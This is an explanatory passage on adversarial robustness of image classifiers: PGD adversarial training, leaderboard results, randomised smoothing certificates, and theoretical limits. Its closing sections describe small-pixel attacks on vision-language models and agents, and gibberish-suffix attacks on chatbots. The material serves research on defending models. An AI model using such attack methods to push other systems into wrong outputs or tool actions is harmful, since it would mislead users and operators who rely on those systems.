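The number of dimensions cannot close this gap, because the ellipsoid already has full dimension. A robust classifier's regions do too, because a confident answer that survives every small change to an image holds throughout a small ball of full dimension. The distance from a photograph to the boundary depends on how quickly the difference between the class scores shrinks as the photograph changes, which the number of dimensions does not measure.

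## How far can the boundary be moved, and what does the epsilon-ball leave out?

Ordinary training lowers the loss at the training images but doesn't limit how fast the loss rises near them. Adversarial training searches the epsilon-ball around each image for the input with the highest loss and trains the network on that input instead. Nearly all the most robust networks use this method.

### Training on the worst input in the ball

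In 2017, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, turned this into a single optimisation problem: find the weights that minimise the worst-case risk, the average of these highest losses. Using the highest loss can change which classifier is best. In the earlier example of robust features, one measurement averages 1 in its class and another averages 0.1 with very little scatter. At the class average, a classifier with weights 1 and 40 has a score of 5 and a cross-entropy loss of 0.007. A classifier that uses only the first measurement, with weight 1, has a score of 1 and a loss of 0.31, so ordinary training favours the first classifier. But an attacker with an l2 budget of 0.5 can lower the first classifier's score by 20 and the second's by only 0.5. The losses become 15 and 0.47, so the second classifier is better under attack.

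A deep network has no such formula for the worst change, so adversarial training searches for it with PGD. One training step on CIFAR-10, with the l-infinity budget, goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and start from a random point in each picture's ball.
2. Move every value by a fixed step, say two grey levels, in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip the result to the ball. If a value was 100 in the original and the limit is eight levels, a move from 107 to 109 ends at 108.
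4. Repeat the move and the clipping several times. Madry and colleagues used seven rounds.
5. Compute how the loss at the final point changes with each weight, and adjust the weights to lower it.

The weight update uses only the final point of the search. If that point is the worst input, lowering the loss there lowers the maximum loss, because a tiny change to the weights hardly moves the worst input. If the search has missed the worst input, the update may leave the maximum loss as high as before.

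Seven rounds require seven extra gradient computations for every weight update. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite an estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. They reduced the computation by training mostly on shrunken pictures with weak attacks, then briefly on full-size pictures with stronger attacks. For a medium-sized vision transformer, shrinking the pictures from 224 to 112 pixels a side in the first stage cut that stage's computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only 2 points.

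### How robust are the best networks?

On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, the network of Madry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The current leader, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), has 73.71%. Several other top entries use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the internal features of an adversarially trained network. The table combines the leaderboard with figures from *VanillaBench* and from Wang and colleagues. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but are divided into 100 classes.

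| Data and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | MeanSparse | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

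The MeanSparse figures may be a little too high. Two MeanSparse networks originally scored 75.28% and 72.08% on the first of these tests, but attacks adapted to the method lowered the scores to 73.10% and 68.94%. Wang and colleagues' network has a billion parameters and trained on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web, whereas most of the ImageNet networks on the leaderboard trained only on ImageNet.

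These scores have hardly moved for two years. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* reported that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

### Turning noise into a guarantee

A stronger attack could lower any of these scores. Randomised smoothing provides a lower bound instead, and it works with networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the exact radius it guarantees in 2019. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer.

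Let p be the probability that the network gives the winning class for a noisy copy. The other classes then share a probability of 1 − p. If p is more than one half, the vote cannot change within an l2 distance of

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.23, the same distance the half-space formula gave for the nearest error when 1% of noisy copies are wrong. This distance is an estimate for an ordinary network, accurate only if the boundary is nearly flat, but it is guaranteed for the vote because a flat boundary is the worst case. Moving the picture by a distance t moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by t. Of all the regions that contain 99% of the original cloud, the one that loses copies fastest is a half-space whose boundary the cloud moves straight toward, and even that region keeps more than half of them until t reaches 0.23.

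The guarantee applies only to the vote, and the underlying network's own boundary may be closer. The guarantee also depends on an estimate of p. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 0.99993, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Certifying a longer distance usually takes stronger noise, which makes the picture harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test pictures at an l2 radius of 0.5, and a change of that size is too faint to see.

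An l2 radius is a poor fit for the l-infinity ball, because it would have to be 1.74 to cover every change of up to eight grey levels in a CIFAR-10 picture. Other methods certify the l-infinity ball directly, but they greatly reduce accuracy. One small network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of only 44.73%. It is provably robust on 32.24% of the test pictures, and AutoAttack finds errors for all but 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points.

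### Why robustness takes more data

In 2018, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that learning a robust classifier can require far more examples than learning an accurate one. In one example of their model, inputs have 3,072 values. The average of one class is 1 or −1 in each value, and the average of the other class has the opposite signs. Each input's values vary around its class average with a standard deviation of 5.

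A learner that has seen a single example can use the example's values as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over 3,072 values, so the classifier gets about 98% of new inputs right. An attacker can choose changes to the input that make the noise add up instead. Changes of 0.25 per value, a quarter of the way to the midpoint between the class averages, reduce the accuracy to about one half. If the learner averages ten examples, the noise in the weights shrinks by a factor of about three, and the classifier gets more than 99.9% of inputs right under the same attack.

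Schmidt and colleagues proved that in such a model a single example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly as the square root of the dimension, whatever the learning method.

Results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. In a 2024 RobustBench entry by Cui and colleagues, a network trained without extra data had a clean accuracy of 85.31% and a robust accuracy of 57.09%. Their other 2024 entry, a slightly shallower network trained with 20 million additional generated images, reached 92.16% and 67.73%. The leading network on RobustBench used 300 million generated images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set.

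However, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* found that each doubling of the training set improved certified robustness by less than the one before, and that longer training on the same images soon stopped helping. Randomised smoothing was more promising because its estimated performance scaled well with the amount of data.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Robust networks usually classify unaltered pictures less accurately than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* compared robust networks from a leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same design. On average, the robust networks were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with the l-infinity budget and 4.0 points less accurate with the l2 budget. The gap was 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. New defences still have this drawback. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*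 (2026) raised a small network's accuracy under a set of attacks by about 5 points but lost some accuracy on unaltered pictures, which it describes as a common trade-off.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2018 that the conflict can be inherent in the data. Their model has one strong feature, which is always 1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with the label. With 3,072 weak features, each with a mean of 0.054 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1, their sum gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. But changing each weak feature by 0.108 can reverse every mean, which makes the sum almost always wrong. A change of that size can't flip the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

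Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on this data, a classifier with a clean error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most 19e under this attack, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

The proof depends on weak features that a small change can make typical of the other class. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that photographs are different, since the distance between images of different classes is several times the usual budget. In principle, a classifier could then be both accurate and robust, and the trade-off would come from limited data or from the way networks are trained. In 2022, Pang and colleagues attributed part of the trade-off to the training objective, which requires the same prediction throughout the ball even where the correct probabilities would vary slightly.

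The experiments suggest that much of the loss in clean accuracy from making networks robust is avoidable. Extra training images raised both clean and robust accuracy for Cui and colleagues. A hybrid on RobustBench that mixes the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one has a clean accuracy of 95.23%, slightly above the leaderboard's ordinary network, and a robust accuracy of 68.06%. But the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10, and even the most accurate robust network in *VanillaBench* is 3.8 points behind, so some of the loss may be unavoidable.

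### Why robustness takes a larger network

Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that a network may also need many more parameters to fit its training data smoothly. In their "law of robustness", a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions, and its steepest slope is at least about

√(nd/p),

for inputs scaled to a length of about 1.

The proof uses concentration of measure, which implies that in high dimension a function with gentle slopes takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs. If the function's steepest slope is L, the chance that it fits n noisy labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the formula.

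A network can memorise n labels with about n parameters, but its slope is then at least √d, where d is the number of values in each picture. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 values each, that slope is at least 55. A slope near 1 requires about nd parameters, or 154 million. If the pictures effectively vary in only 20 dimensions, one million would be enough. The estimate is therefore very uncertain for photographs, which are also less concentrated than the theorem assumes. The theorem gives a minimum size and doesn't guarantee that training a network of that size will find a smooth solution.

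Larger networks tend to be more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues trained two networks with 300 million generated images, and the larger one had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, compared with 71.59% for the smaller. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that a tenfold increase in model size lowered the success rate of attacks by about 13.4% on average, compared with 3.2% for a tenfold increase in data. Most of those attacks were not small-norm, so the figures may differ inside the epsilon-ball.

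### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on network size, the number of training images and the quality of generated images. They predicted from the trends that robust accuracy would rise slowly and level off at about 90%. On these trends, scaling up the current method would never reach 100%, and getting far beyond 74% would take an impractical amount of compute.

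They then showed people some of the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. From this small study they estimated that people's accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer fitted their original labels. A network's answer on such a picture may be reasonable even though it is counted as an error.

This is compatible with the wide separation between classes in CIFAR-10, because the distances between photographs don't measure how close each one is to the point where a person would change their mind. A change of eight grey levels is far too small to turn one photograph in the dataset into another with a different label. But some of these tiny photographs are hard to recognise to begin with, and a small change may be enough to make a blurred cat look more like a dog.

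### Changes that the ball gets wrong

The usual definition of robust accuracy requires the original label everywhere in the ball, so it penalises a classifier for changing its label when the true class changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2020 on MNIST, where the usual budget is much larger. They altered images within the ball so that a person would see a different digit, while networks with certified robustness wrongly kept the original label, as the definition requires.

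The ball also leaves out changes that a person would hardly notice. Brightening a whole photograph by 20 grey levels takes it well outside a ball of radius eight. If the photograph contains a sharp edge between black and white, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes some values by 255. Small rotations and shifts can fool ordinary classifiers, and robustness to small pixel changes does not reliably protect against them.

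Protection under one norm may not carry over to another. According to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, Schott and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had trained on l-infinity changes. Its accuracy fell to 35% under l2 attacks and to 0% under l0 attacks. Schott and colleagues called this overfitting to one norm, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replied that the network had done what it was trained to do, because the best boundary depends on the norm.

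They proved this for two concentric spheres. In the l2 norm, the best boundary is a sphere halfway between them. For radii of 1 and 1.3, it lies 0.15 from each. In the l-infinity norm, a point is on the best boundary if a growing cube around it touches both spheres at the same time. Above the inner sphere's north pole, the bottom face of the cube touches the inner sphere and its top corners touch the outer one. If the cube's half-width is Δ, this happens in 500 dimensions when

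499Δ² + (1 + 2Δ)² = 1.3²,

so Δ is 0.033. The corners of a cube stick out so far in high dimension that the centre has to stay close to the inner sphere. An l2 attacker starting at the pole therefore needs to move only 0.033, less than a quarter of the distance to the best l2 boundary.

Robustness to changes in one norm can carry over considerably to others. Wang and colleagues trained their billion-parameter network only against l-infinity changes, yet it had a robust accuracy of 70.4% for l2 changes of length 2 and 46.7% for l1 changes of size 75.

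Many real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small in any norm. Brown and colleagues showed in 2017 that a conspicuous printed patch beside an object could determine a classifier's answer. In 2018, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues reviewed the security scenarios in the research literature and found little support for the idea that attackers must make imperceptible changes. Someone uploading a forbidden picture, for example, can usually crop it, add a border or choose another picture.

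Robustness near photographs also doesn't guarantee that a network will classify other images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks chose different classes. Sixty people chose between the same two classes. Each of the four networks agreed with individual participants on 48.6% to 51.3% of its pictures, while the majority choice of the other participants matched the individual's choice on 85.0% to 86.8%.

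The two networks' average of about 50% follows from the design, because they disagree on every picture and so exactly one of them matches each human choice. A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures are deliberately difficult, but the gap shows that even robust networks have some boundaries in different places from people's.

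### Why researchers still use the ball

A network that changes its answer when a pixel moves by a few grey levels has a fault, whether or not an attacker would exploit it. Testing a classifier on clear pictures with changes inside the epsilon-ball can reveal such faults, though passing the test doesn't show that the classifier is safe. To find these faults, the ball can be much smaller than the set of changes that people would ignore.

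Anyone can also measure whether a change lies within the epsilon-ball without asking a panel of people, and two laboratories can apply the same test to different networks. This matters because defences have often appeared stronger than they were. RobustBench counts more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness and reports that it is still unclear which approaches work. No comparable certificate exists for "every change that a person would ignore", because nobody can write that set as a formula.

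RobustBench also lists benefits of robust networks beyond resisting perturbations within the epsilon-ball. Studies have found that these networks can be easier to interpret, serve as better starting points for learning new tasks, and resist some kinds of change they were not trained on.

### Models that read pictures and text

Chatbots that accept images still fail this minimal test. Attacks by Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar fooled Qwen3-VL in more than a third of trials while changing each pixel by at most 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget. Qwen3-VL is far larger than most robust classifiers and was trained on far more data, so scale alone has not moved its decision boundaries outside the epsilon-ball.

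Vision-language models convert a picture into vectors and pass them to a language model, so the probability of each word in the reply changes smoothly with the pixels, as a classifier's logits do. The input gradient therefore exists for any reply an attacker might want. When the model is an agent that acts on the picture, an attack can do more than cause a wrong description. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, cites a study of such agents that found systematic weaknesses under adversarial changes, both in linking words to parts of a picture and in using tools.

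The evidence on the leading closed models is weaker. Outsiders cannot compute these models' gradients without the weights, so they must rely on perturbations that transfer from other networks. The post *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby* reports adversarial pictures that transferred to GPT-4 and Claude 3, but newer models have long since replaced both.

Text has no direct equivalent of the small-norm ball. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and no token lies 1/255 of the way from "cat" to "dog". Even a one-letter edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "now" becomes "not". Researchers can limit the number of changed tokens, much as an l0 bound limits the number of changed pixels, but the meaning may still change. They can also make small changes to the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, but the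 resulting vectors usually don't correspond to any text.

People who attack chatbots seldom need to stay close to an original text. They can add a string of gibberish or write an entirely new request. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that language models are like image models in how many such inputs they have. For any next token, there are probably exponentially many meaningless sequences after which a language model would predict that token with high probability.

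Adversarial training also works for text, using attack prompts instead of altered images. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a study involving the research organisation FAR.AI, compared how attack and defence improve with more computation. Attacks improved faster than defences for every model tested, but the trends suggested that defenders with larger, adversarially trained models might eventually gain the advantage.
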